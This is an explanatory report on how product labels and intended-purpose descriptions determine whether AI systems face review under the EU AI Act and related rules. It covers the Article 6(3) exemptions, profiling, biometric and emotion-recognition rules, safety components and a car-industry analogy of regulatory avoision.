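# How the label given to an AI system decides whether it is reviewed

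## What does it mean for a label to decide whether an AI system is reviewed?

Governments and companies check some AI systems before anyone may use them, and sometimes again during use. In the European Union, a company that sells software for scoring job applicants has to test and document it and arrange for people to oversee it. A defence ministry may have lawyers examine a new weapon, an exporter may need a licence, and an AI laboratory may run safety evaluations before it releases a model. In this report, "review" means any check that a law, a contract or a company's own policy requires before or during use.

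No authority reviews every AI system. Each rule has a trigger, a fact about a system that makes review compulsory, and a system without it is not reviewed, however capable it is. Some triggers are facts that an outsider could measure, while others depend on how the maker labels the product. A company that calls its software an assistant, for example, implies that somebody else makes the decision. If the rule applies only to software that makes decisions, that label can decide whether the software is reviewed.

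### What sets off a review

Some rules apply only to certain kinds of system. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies mostly to "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Software that only executes rules its programmers wrote by hand falls outside that definition. A welfare office could use such software to refuse a claim and have no obligations under the Act.

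Other rules look to what the thing is for. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give a clear case: the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, but permits it for medical reasons. The medical version then falls into the high-risk category, which carries the Act's main duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. What counts is the intended purpose, the use that the provider names in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. (The provider is the party that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name; the party that uses it is the deployer.)

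A rule can also depend on the part a system plays in a decision. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) report in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". Such a rule might not cover a program that ranks four hundred applicants for a recruiter who reads the top ten.

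For the largest models, lawmakers have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and adds further duties, once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use the compute threshold as a proxy for capabilities and risks. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind target capability more directly in their own policies, setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

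Whether a system has been released can also decide whether it is reviewed. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the enforcement provisions of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, apply only when a developer releases a system externally. If a company ran the same model internally, with fewer safeguards and with access to its own code, those provisions would not apply. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers internal use but does not define the key word "extensively".

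Using compute and releasing a system usually leave records. A system's purpose and its role in a decision depend much more on documents the provider writes, so the choice of words can affect those two review triggers the most.

### Why rules sort systems into categories

Reviewing every AI system would be expensive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a system into line with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. Spending that on a spam filter would protect hardly anyone, and reviewing the filter would leave officials less time to review software that ranks job applicants.

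Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" among scholars or officials, who apply the term to systems that use risk analysis and categorisation to inform regulatory decisions. Fry argues that such a model can keep the benefits of AI while dealing with the most serious harms. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as leaving minimal-risk systems alone on the same reasoning, because their risks are acceptable and regulating them would do more harm to businesses and public bodies than it would prevent.

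With categories, a company can also know whether a product is likely to need review before spending money on it. A start-up that wants to monitor examinations can find its product on the Act's list of high-risk uses and budget for review, while one that sorts holiday photographs can go ahead without it. The answer is not always certain, because the Article 6(3) filter allows a provider to declare a listed system not high-risk if its task is narrow, preparatory or corrective, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that the official documents so far contain no specific method for calculating risk.

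Whether a label selects the right systems for review depends largely on how well its criteria fit the review's aim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes several possible thresholds. One based on development cost would confine regulation to capital-intensive models and spare smaller competitors. One based on how well a model finds software vulnerabilities would pick out models that could help with cyberattacks, and one based on the number of commercial users would pick out models that much of the economy depends on. None of these would be much use for finding a biased hiring program, which may be cheap to develop, have few commercial users and be poor at finding software vulnerabilities.

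### Five labels and one model

Companies use the everyday words "sensor", "tool", "assistant", "infrastructure" and "decision-maker" loosely, but each implies how many steps and human choices lie between a system's output and its effect on a person or a target. None of these words is a risk level in the AI Act.

Suppose a company trains an image-recognition model that finds the people in a video of a room and scores what each of them seems to be doing. The company sells it to a university for use in examination halls. The trained model is the same in every row below, but its description and what the university does with the output change.

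| Label | Implied distance from output to effect | Version for the examination hall | Review that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Long: the output is a measurement, and somebody else works out what to do about it | Counts the people in the hall so that staff can adjust the ventilation | None compulsory under the AI Act, since the risk is minimal |
| Tool | A person sets the task and uses the result in work of their own | Cuts recordings into clips and sorts them by desk before an examiner looks into a complaint | Possibly none, if the provider relies on the Article 6(3) filter |
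| Assistant | One human choice: the output is advice that a person may ignore | Flags candidates who seem to be cheating, and an invigilator decides | High-risk duties under the AI Act; perhaps nothing under a rule limited to "controlling" factors |
| Infrastructure | Open: other companies build on it and choose the effects | Sold as a general vision service, with examinations as one use among many | Duties for general-purpose models, if it is versatile enough to count as one; the high-risk duties pass to whoever builds the examination product |
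| Decision-maker | None: the output takes effect by itself | Ends a candidate's examination when the score passes a limit | High-risk duties, and review under the "controlling" rule as well |

Some of these differences are real. Counting heads for the ventilation is very different from accusing a student of cheating, and it would be odd to review the two in the same way. The difference between an assistant and a decision-maker is harder to judge. It consists of one invigilator, and Yew and colleagues note that people tend to over-rely on AI advice. If an invigilator with forty screens accepts every flag, the system is close to making the decisions itself, but it is still labelled an assistant.

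The same step matters in war. On a drone, the model could mark vehicles on an operator's screen, or it could choose a vehicle and fire. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A model that only marks vehicles does not meet that definition, even if it finds them equally well.

### Three ways to go unreviewed

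A capability can escape review because the rule never covered it, because an exemption applies, or because it falls into a category with lighter requirements. Yew and colleagues use this division to sort the ways firms might work around the AI Act. Each route leaves a different amount of duty in place and calls for a different remedy.

If a rule doesn't cover a system, nobody has any duties under that rule for the system. The welfare office's hand-written program is one example. Yew and colleagues describe a less clear case, in which a company runs its models outside the EU and has staff there read the output before they decide something about a person in Europe. The Act applies to foreign companies when the system's output "is used in the Union", and the company could argue that only a human decision reached the EU. A recital partly addresses this by extending the Act to output intended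 for use in the Union, but courts have not yet decided whether a decision that a person based on an AI system's output still counts as the system's output. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify the definition.

An exemption excuses a system that the rule covers, provided it meets certain conditions. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or carry certain transparency duties. An authority can at least ask whether a system meets such conditions, though the answer may not be obvious. Kwon and Casper find the boundary between exempt research and operational internal use unclear in several frameworks. A model that a laboratory uses in-house to write code for its next model could plausibly fall on either side.

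Some duties still apply to a system placed in a lighter category. The "infrastructure" row of the table is an example. Yew and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a firm with a product for schools presents it as a general-purpose model that happens to have educational uses. The firm reaches the same classrooms but meets fewer requirements. The dispute is then about which category the product belongs in. They suggest that independent third parties should assess the risk instead of the provider.

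### Relabelling, honest description and gaps

We can know how a system escaped review without knowing whether anyone did anything underhand. A case from the American car industry is useful because the motive is on record.

Chrysler introduced the PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled car, for the 2001 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires each manufacturer to meet an average fuel economy standard across the vehicles it sells. NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Program Annual Update Calendar Year 2001* (2002) gives that year's standards as 27.5 miles per gallon for passenger cars and 20.7 for light trucks. The PT Cruiser got 27. It shared a platform with an ordinary car, the Dodge Neon, but according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, regulators accepted it as a truck because it had a flat rear floor and removable back seats. The Environmental Protection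 Agency, which regulates pollution, continued to treat it as a car.

Counting the PT Cruiser as a truck helped the company meet the fuel-economy standard for its truck fleet. A fleet of large SUVs that get 15 miles per gallon falls well short of the standard, but selling two PT Cruisers with each SUV raises the fleet average (total miles divided by total fuel) to about 21.3, which passes. NHTSA's figures put DaimlerChrysler's actual light-truck average for 2001 at exactly 20.7, after credits for alternative-fuel vehicles. The Autopian's *How NHTSA Killing The ‘Light-Truck’ Loophole Could Have Strange Outcomes* reprints a 2002 story from the trade paper Automotive News in which a Chrysler spokesman, Jan Zverina, said of the truck classification, "The primary advantage is CAFE" (the fleet-average rule).

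The lower standard for light trucks was meant to spare working vehicles, not to create a loophole. The category dates from the 1970s, when light trucks made up only 20% of the market, as Automotive Fleet reported. By 2001 they were 47% of production, and many of them carried families. The category no longer matched its purpose, and Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser to qualify for it. Regulators eventually responded with new rules based on a vehicle's dimensions, under which the PT Cruiser would no longer count as a truck (Mayne, 2006, *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*).

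This sort of conduct is called avoision, and it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues include a behaviour in their study if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. The AI Act gives firms a strong economic reason for avoision, because compliance is expensive and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue make open defiance more expensive still.

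Those conditions don't include motive, so they are better for predicting avoision than for proving it. Several different situations look the same from outside. The university's people-counter goes unreviewed because it really does count people. The hand-written welfare program goes unreviewed because the lawmakers' definition excludes it, and no one had to relabel anything. It would be deliberate relabelling if the brochure for a cheating detector changed from "detects misconduct" to "organises video" while the software and its use stayed the same. To show that, an investigator would need the old brochure or a statement as candid as the one from Chrysler's spokesman. Such evidence is scarce for AI so far. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields.

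Some workarounds are worthwhile. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) borrows a test from patent law, under which a competitor who invents a real alternative to a patented device may sell it, but one who merely swaps in a known substitute for a part still infringes. Removable seats look like a mere swap. A developer who stays under a compute threshold by finding a way to train an equally capable model with less compute has invented something, and Burk's test would count that in the developer's favour, even though using less compute doesn't make the model safer.

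## When does the EU AI Act treat a system as a tool rather than a high-risk system?

The AI Act has no legal category called "tool". A provider who wants a product to count as an ordinary tool can argue that the software is not an AI system at all, or that the product is not meant for any use on the Act's high-risk list. If the use is on the list, the provider can still argue under Article 6(3) that the product plays only a minor role in that use, unless the system profiles people. The provider makes all these judgements itself, before the product goes on sale.

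The Act's text on these points is brief, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission opened the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. It had been due by 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), a news report by an association of privacy professionals. The Commission's target for a final version was the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide to the draft, and by early December the Commission appeared not to have adopted one. Neither the draft nor the final version is binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, Secure Privacy expects the national market surveillance authorities,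 which enforce the Act, to start from the Commission's interpretation.

### From software to a listed use

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) covers software that infers its outputs from its input, whether or not it adapts after deployment. The definition lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs, so a provider cannot avoid the Act by calling its product an adviser. But the European Commission notes that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the definition, and the welfare office's hand-written program would be one of them.

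Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first, Article 6(1), covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The filter in Article 6(3) does not apply to these systems.

Under Article 6(2), a stand-alone system can be high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software for schools or employers is therefore high-risk only if Annex III names that particular use. The Commission can add a use only by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, under conditions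 in Article 7.

Annex III is a closed list, so similar systems can be treated differently. It covers software for recruiting and selecting people, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so a program that ranks candidates for a recruiter is on the list. The European Commission reads the list as excluding a program that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker, because the job-seeker runs it and no employer controls it. Both programs could use the same matching model. The list also includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software that scores companies from their balance sheets. The law-enforcement entries do not cover an AI system that an accounting firm uses to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, because the firm is acting for itself and not for the police.

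These differences depend on who uses a system and whom it affects, but the provider describes them. The Commission therefore reads all of the provider's documents together, and the instructions, contracts, advertisements and technical files must agree on what the product is for. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. If the provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and sets no consistent limits, the Commission will take its purpose to include high-risk uses. This is mainly a problem for general-purpose assistants.

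A manual that described the examination-hall software as "organising video" would therefore not help a company that promised in its brochure to catch cheats. A company that made only the modest claim in every document would be harder to challenge, because an authority would have to argue from what the software can do.

### The duties at stake

The Act places duties on both the company that makes a high-risk system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training and testing data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must give deployers adequate instructions and make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. It must also have a quality-management system, complete a conformity assessment before sale, register the system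 in an EU database, and plan how to monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Public bodies and some companies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that outside assessment bodies are currently relevant to only one of the eight areas, biometrics. A company that sells high-risk recruitment software checks its own product against the Act's requirements. If the filter applies, it instead writes a short explanation of why those requirements do not apply. Both are self-assessments, but only the high-risk one comes with a detailed standard and a technical file that an authority can inspect.

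### Four ways through the filter

The filter has four alternative conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough. The system must be intended to

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review; or
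- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission explains in the draft that providers don't have to assess risk separately from these conditions, and that a system may meet them even though some risks remain. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers should also read them in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), under which the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. However, in the chapter on recruitment, the Commission asks providers to examine a system's possible effect on careers and the risk of discrimination, which seems hard to distinguish from assessing risk.

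A system performs a narrow procedural task if, for example, it turns unstructured data into structured data, detects duplicates, or sorts university applications by the level of course the applicant chose. The Commission describes one such system for visa offices. It scans each file, converts it to text, puts the documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some of them "less useful", assessed credibility or suggested what the official should do next. Scoring and ranking also disqualify a system, because they involve a value judgement about the material.

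The condition on improving human work requires a finished piece of work with a result. Software that polishes a person's draft meets it, and so does software that links a decision's conclusions to the supporting evidence. The Commission points out that the legislators chose the word "improve" instead of "review". Software that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one is no longer improving the original. An improvement also must not change anyone's rights or economic position. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since the draft allows software that flags contradictions in finished work, but an official who sees such a flag may well reverse the decision.

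Software that looks for patterns in past decisions may play a larger part. The standard example, from the Act's recitals, is a system that checks whether a teacher's grading has become inconsistent. A person must finish the assessment before the system starts. The system may compare that assessment with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new result. If its findings lead anyone to reopen a case, a person must reconsider everything that mattered the first time, so the system should explain each discrepancy and not merely flag it. The Commission would exempt software that audits completed eligibility checks at a benefits office, provided nobody uses it to appraise the staff.

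A preparatory task comes before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The recital's examples of preparatory tasks are indexing, searching and linking files. Whether a task is preparatory depends on how close it is to the final decision. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines is preparatory, since its output is general information. Software that tells the official how those provisions apply to the claimant evaluates the case, and the Commission treats that output as decisive even if the official is free to ignore it.

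### Profiling closes the filter

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the Annex III list, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Because AI systems are automated, a provider only has to check whether the input includes personal data and whether the purpose is to evaluate a person.

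Handling personal data is not in itself profiling. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. Customs software does not profile anyone when it estimates a shipment's risk from its route, description and payment method, because it is assessing goods.

The profiling rule can also protect people other than job applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses software during recruitment to find decisions that depart from company policy. This could meet the condition on detecting patterns, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Because that is profiling, the software's supplier cannot use the filter.

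Many of the uses in Annex III involve evaluating people, such as applicants, students, borrowers or suspects. Software that performs the evaluation will usually profile them, and a system listed in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk. The exemption therefore mostly covers clerical work around the evaluation, and a provider who concentrates on its four conditions may neglect the harder question of whether the system profiles people.

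### Adding a person, or splitting the software

Companies often describe a product as an aid because a person makes the final decision. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission rejects this as a reason to exclude a system from the Annex III list. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if a company could escape the category by providing it.

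Under paragraph 71, human involvement plays a smaller role, within the filter. The kind and amount of work people do can help show that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. If officials read every file and write every assessment, that supports a claim that the software only does the filing. A provider cannot get the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve the output.

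This makes the Act stricter than Workday's "controlling" rule. The examination software stays high-risk even if an invigilator confirms each accusation, because it monitors students for cheating and does more than prepare the evidence.

A company might instead divide its product into modules and claim the filter for each. Under paragraph 75, however, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so a module loses an exemption it would have had alone. The same applies to AI agents, programs that carry out linked actions and coordinate with one another, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

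Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly. It denies the filter to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and does not mention what the agents do together. Read literally, this would make an agent that only thanks applicants for applying high-risk because another agent gave it their names. Paragraph 75 is probably closer to what the Commission means, but the final version should make this clear.

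Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable. The function must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case. Putting it in a separate file or pricing it separately would not be enough, because the test depends on where its output goes.

### A recruitment product in three releases

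Suppose a company sells hiring software to employers. The first release reads CVs and copies each applicant's degrees, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search. The second sorts the applications, and the third ranks the applicants.

The first release passes the filter. In its draft, the European Commission lists an almost identical product as exempt, but its reasoning is inconsistent. It describes the task as narrow and procedural but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Elsewhere, it treats converting file formats and classifying degrees into standard categories as preparatory. The company could probably rely on either condition.

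If software that organises CVs does not recognise a foreign degree and leaves the field blank, the applicant will not appear when a recruiter searches for graduates. The Commission's view that organising CVs has no material impact on recruitment therefore holds only if the software extracts information accurately. Providers have to demonstrate accuracy for high-risk systems, but not for exempt ones.

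The classification of the second release depends on what "sorts" means. The Commission's general page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use, but the draft guidelines distinguish between kinds of sorting. Sorting applications by vacancy, or by the type of degree the applicant reports, is like sorting university applications by level, so the filter should apply. Sorting them into "promising" and "less promising" is a value judgement that affects who reads them, so the filter does not apply, even if the company has not ranked anybody.

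Recruitment software can be high-risk even if the employer sets the criteria. In another of the Commission's examples, recruiters enter the experience, skills or education they want, and software searches job boards and an agency's own CVs for matching profiles and returns a shortlist. The Commission classes that software as high-risk, yet a recruiter could type the same criteria into the search box of the exempt database. The Commission's draft gives no reason for the different treatment. It may be that a plain search returns every record with a given entry, while the sourcing software assesses which profiles match. If so, the company could lose its exemption by listing search results by relevance instead of alphabetically.

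The third release scores each applicant against the job description and shows the recruiter the best five. It is high-risk for two independent reasons. First, a ranking appreciably influences the decision, which is enough under the draft even though recruiters can overrule it. Second, the software profiles applicants by using personal data to judge how suitable they are for a job. Even if the company persuaded an authority that ranking was only preparation, the profiling rule would still make the system high-risk. That rule probably also applies to the "promising" pile in the second release.

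Adding the ranking also affects the CV reader, which was exempt in the first release. The reader now supplies the data that the software scores, so the two form one high-risk system. The company would struggle to argue that the reader should be treated separately. It would have a stronger case for an interview scheduler, because the Commission exempts one that matches calendars and sends reminders, and the scheduler's output does not feed the scores.

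Other features that a hiring product might include show how small the deciding difference can be.

| Feature | Position under the draft guidelines | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | On the list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task | The recruiter has already set the requirements |
| Chooses the necessary qualifications itself from a short account of the job | High-risk | The software affects who can apply with any chance of success |
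| Checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register | On the list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task | The output is only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Audits past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | On the list, but exempt as pattern detection | The decisions are complete, and the software evaluates no identifiable person |
| Gives applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk | The software profiles the applicants |
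| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not on the list | The software does not recruit or select anyone |

### What an exempt provider still has to do

If the company relies on the filter, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to the company or the employers who buy the product. Other law, such as data protection law, still applies. The company has to write down its assessment before the product goes on the market. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the Annex III list, state which filter condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The company also has to register the product in the EU database.

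In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a disputed plan to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems. The plan is reasonable in that these systems are supposed to be low-risk and registering them costs money. But without registration, an authority might never learn that a company had claimed the exemption, and so might not know to ask for the company's assessment.

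The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept registration in a simpler form. They call it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in a recital to the amending regulation. Under the amendment, providers no longer have to summarize in the entry their grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They must still state the system's purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that a company regards its software as "preparatory", but not why. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The Commission encourages employers to look up the exemption before they buy.

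Market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system they suspect is in the wrong category and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, without having to show bad faith. But the Commission describes penalties for misclassification as applying where a provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. To impose them, an authority would need evidence of that purpose, like the evidence Chrysler's spokesman gave for the PT Cruiser. The Commission can also change the filter by adopting a delegated act that adds a condition or modifies one of the existing four.

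### December 2027 and August 2028

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The main official reason was that companies lacked the technical standards needed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, only in October 2026. More than 110 EU-based businesses and other groups had lobbied for a two-year pause. IAPP reports that the Commission's own delay with the classification guidelines helped speed the amendments through.

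The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to a recital, one unit is enough to qualify a whole type and model for this exemption. A company that sells a single copy of its CV-ranking software before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without any of the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design.

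## How does EU law treat AI described as a sensor or as infrastructure?

The AI Act has no category called "sensor". Its high-risk list includes "critical infrastructure", but software does not become high-risk just by being used there. A camera that watches people can be banned, high-risk or neither, depending on what its software works out about them. Software that helps to run a lift or a power grid is high-risk only if it counts as a "safety component". Providers describe their own products, so their wording can affect both classifications. But part of the definition of a safety component depends on what happens when the software fails, which a provider cannot change by describing the product differently.

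### Checking a face or finding one

Biometric verification confirms that a person is who they claim to be. At an automated border gate, for example, software compares the traveller's face with the photograph on their passport chip. The Act does not class this as high-risk. Remote biometric identification works out who somebody is by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. It is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the Act bans the police from using it in real time in public places, with a few exceptions, such as searching for missing persons.

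The legislators reasoned that identification systems can process the data of many people who have done nothing to take part, while verification probably has only a minor impact. In an example from the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, the border gate becomes a remote identification system if it also compares each face with a criminal database, such as Interpol's, even though the camera is the same. The extra comparison could lead to an arrest.

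Other examples are harder to reconcile with that one. The Commission treats cameras on a stadium's walls as high-risk if they match faces in the crowd against a database after an incident. A camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans is not high-risk, because each fan has to step in front of it. A check against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced-off city square is also not high-risk if visitors must stand in a marked zone and face the scanner. Yet the traveller at the border gate also faces the camera deliberately. The visitors to the square know in advance that they will face biometric checks, which might explain the difference, but the Commission says informing people is not enough to make them actively involved.

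The "smart corridor" is another doubtful case. It photographs people from several angles as they walk into a concert and compares the images with a database of registered visitors. The Commission considers that registered visitors take part actively, but the system also has to scan the faces of unregistered people, whom security staff or automatic doors turn away.

Many sensors raise none of these questions because they don't use biometric data. The biometric entries don't cover a thermal camera that counts train passengers or software that follows a suspect by a red scarf. Purpose can still matter, since a thermal camera that detects people crossing a border at an unauthorised place is high-risk under the migration entries.

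### Emotions and physical states

Under the EU AI Act, an emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. A system that infers emotions from the content of a text does not count. The Act generally classifies emotion recognition systems as high-risk, and bans them in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons.

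According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, pain and fatigue are physical states, so software that detects them is not recognising emotions. Detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition either, unless the software concludes that the person is happy. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not infer from their faces that they are unhappy. Giving an emotion another name does not change how the software is classified, so software that detects an "angry attitude" is still inferring an emotion.

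The legislators treated emotions more strictly for two reasons. They doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought workers and students were in a weak position to object. Neither reason applies as strongly to an alarm that wakes a driver. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that expressions of pain and fatigue can be mistaken for emotions. Telling them apart may require information about the person's circumstances that biometric data doesn't provide.

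The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also found it unclear whether detecting a "mood" counts. The European Commission's later draft suggests that it does. The draft classifies a smartwatch "mood monitor" as high-risk when it infers from voice and heart rate that the wearer is sad or bored, even if only the wearer sees the result.

### A camera in a driver's cabin

Suppose a company makes a camera that tracks a driver's eyelids, gaze, posture and facial expression. The first version sounds an alarm when the driver seems to be falling asleep. The European Commission gives almost the same example and says such a system is not high-risk, because fatigue is not an emotion.

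An update then makes the software also report, from the same measurements, whether the driver is "calm", "irritable" or "low", which is emotion recognition. In a private car, this makes the system high-risk, and the driver has to be told about it. In a delivery van, where the driver is at work, the mood reading is banned unless the medical or safety exception applies. The ban has been in force since February 2025. The Act's transparency duties, which include informing people about emotion recognition, have applied since August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The company therefore has to deal with the ban and the transparency duties before the high-risk duties begin.

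Two systems can be classified differently even when they take the same measurements. In its draft, the Commission lists body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gazes as the inputs to both the drowsiness camera and a high-risk system that measures whether video-game players are excited or frustrated.

The difference in treatment partly reflects a difference in risk. An engineer can check a fatigue reading against whether the driver's eyes were shut, and the alarm may prevent a crash. A mood reading is harder to check, and a manager could hold it against the driver. Outputs between the two are difficult to classify. If the company sold an "alertness score" that fell when the driver frowned as well as when their eyelids drooped, the score might partly measure mood. An inspector would have to test what changes the score, because the label would not show it.

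In a footnote to its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission suggests that, for products being put on the market, the ban could extend to technology that is merely "capable of inferring emotions". The ban might then apply to a system whatever its label. But the Commission does not develop the idea, and taken literally it could cover an ordinary fatigue camera.

The company could also argue that the mood reading is for safety, because angry drivers are dangerous. If this argument succeeded, the reading would be high-risk instead of banned. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the Commission limits the safety exception to what is strictly necessary to protect life and health, and forbids reusing the data for other purposes. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's guide, adds that software for detecting burnout or depression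 at work remains banned. The exception might cover a warning that only the driver hears, but it would not cover a weekly mood report for the depot manager.

Even a system treated as detecting fatigue could fall under other entries on the list. The employment entries could apply if the employer bought it to appraise its drivers. The drowsiness camera in the Commission's example also detects "sudden health issues", yet elsewhere the draft classifies software as high-risk if it infers patients' health from their gait and sorts them into categories. The Commission does not explain how to reconcile the two examples.

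The company avoids the emotion rules by saying that the camera prevents accidents, but a component meant to prevent accidents is a safety component.

### Function and failure

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health, safety or property, whatever its purpose.

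According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers have a high degree of control over the function test because they define the system's purpose in their own documents. They have less control over the failure test, which is judged on the system's architecture and an analysis of how it could fail.

Under the function test, software that stops a robot when a person enters its cell is a safety component. So is software that detects worn parts, if a broken part could hurt someone. Optimising performance, making a product more comfortable, handling bills and quality control of aspects of the product unrelated to safety are not safety functions.

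The failure test can bring some of these products back into scope. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component if a fault would only leave them cold or raise their bill. Selling either product as an "energy optimiser" would not change whether it counts as a safety component.

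The same applies to lift software that times the doors for efficiency, since a fault could injure somebody, and to lane assistance that a carmaker presents as a better driving experience. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience does not count. Most smart thermostats count as comfort products, but the Commission warns that some may not, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them.

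A safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to needs a third-party conformity assessment. Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer avoid this assessment by following official standards, but the Commission says the component is still high-risk if the manufacturer does so.

The cabin fatigue camera could be a high-risk safety component under the AI Act and still be subject to few of the Act's duties directly. Laws on cars are listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by that section. EU legislators are supposed to add corresponding requirements to the laws on those products instead.

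### What the 2026 amendment changed

The original Article 3(14) already contained both tests, but legislators worried that it was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore defined "safety function" by the provider's intended purpose and added three paragraphs to Article 6.

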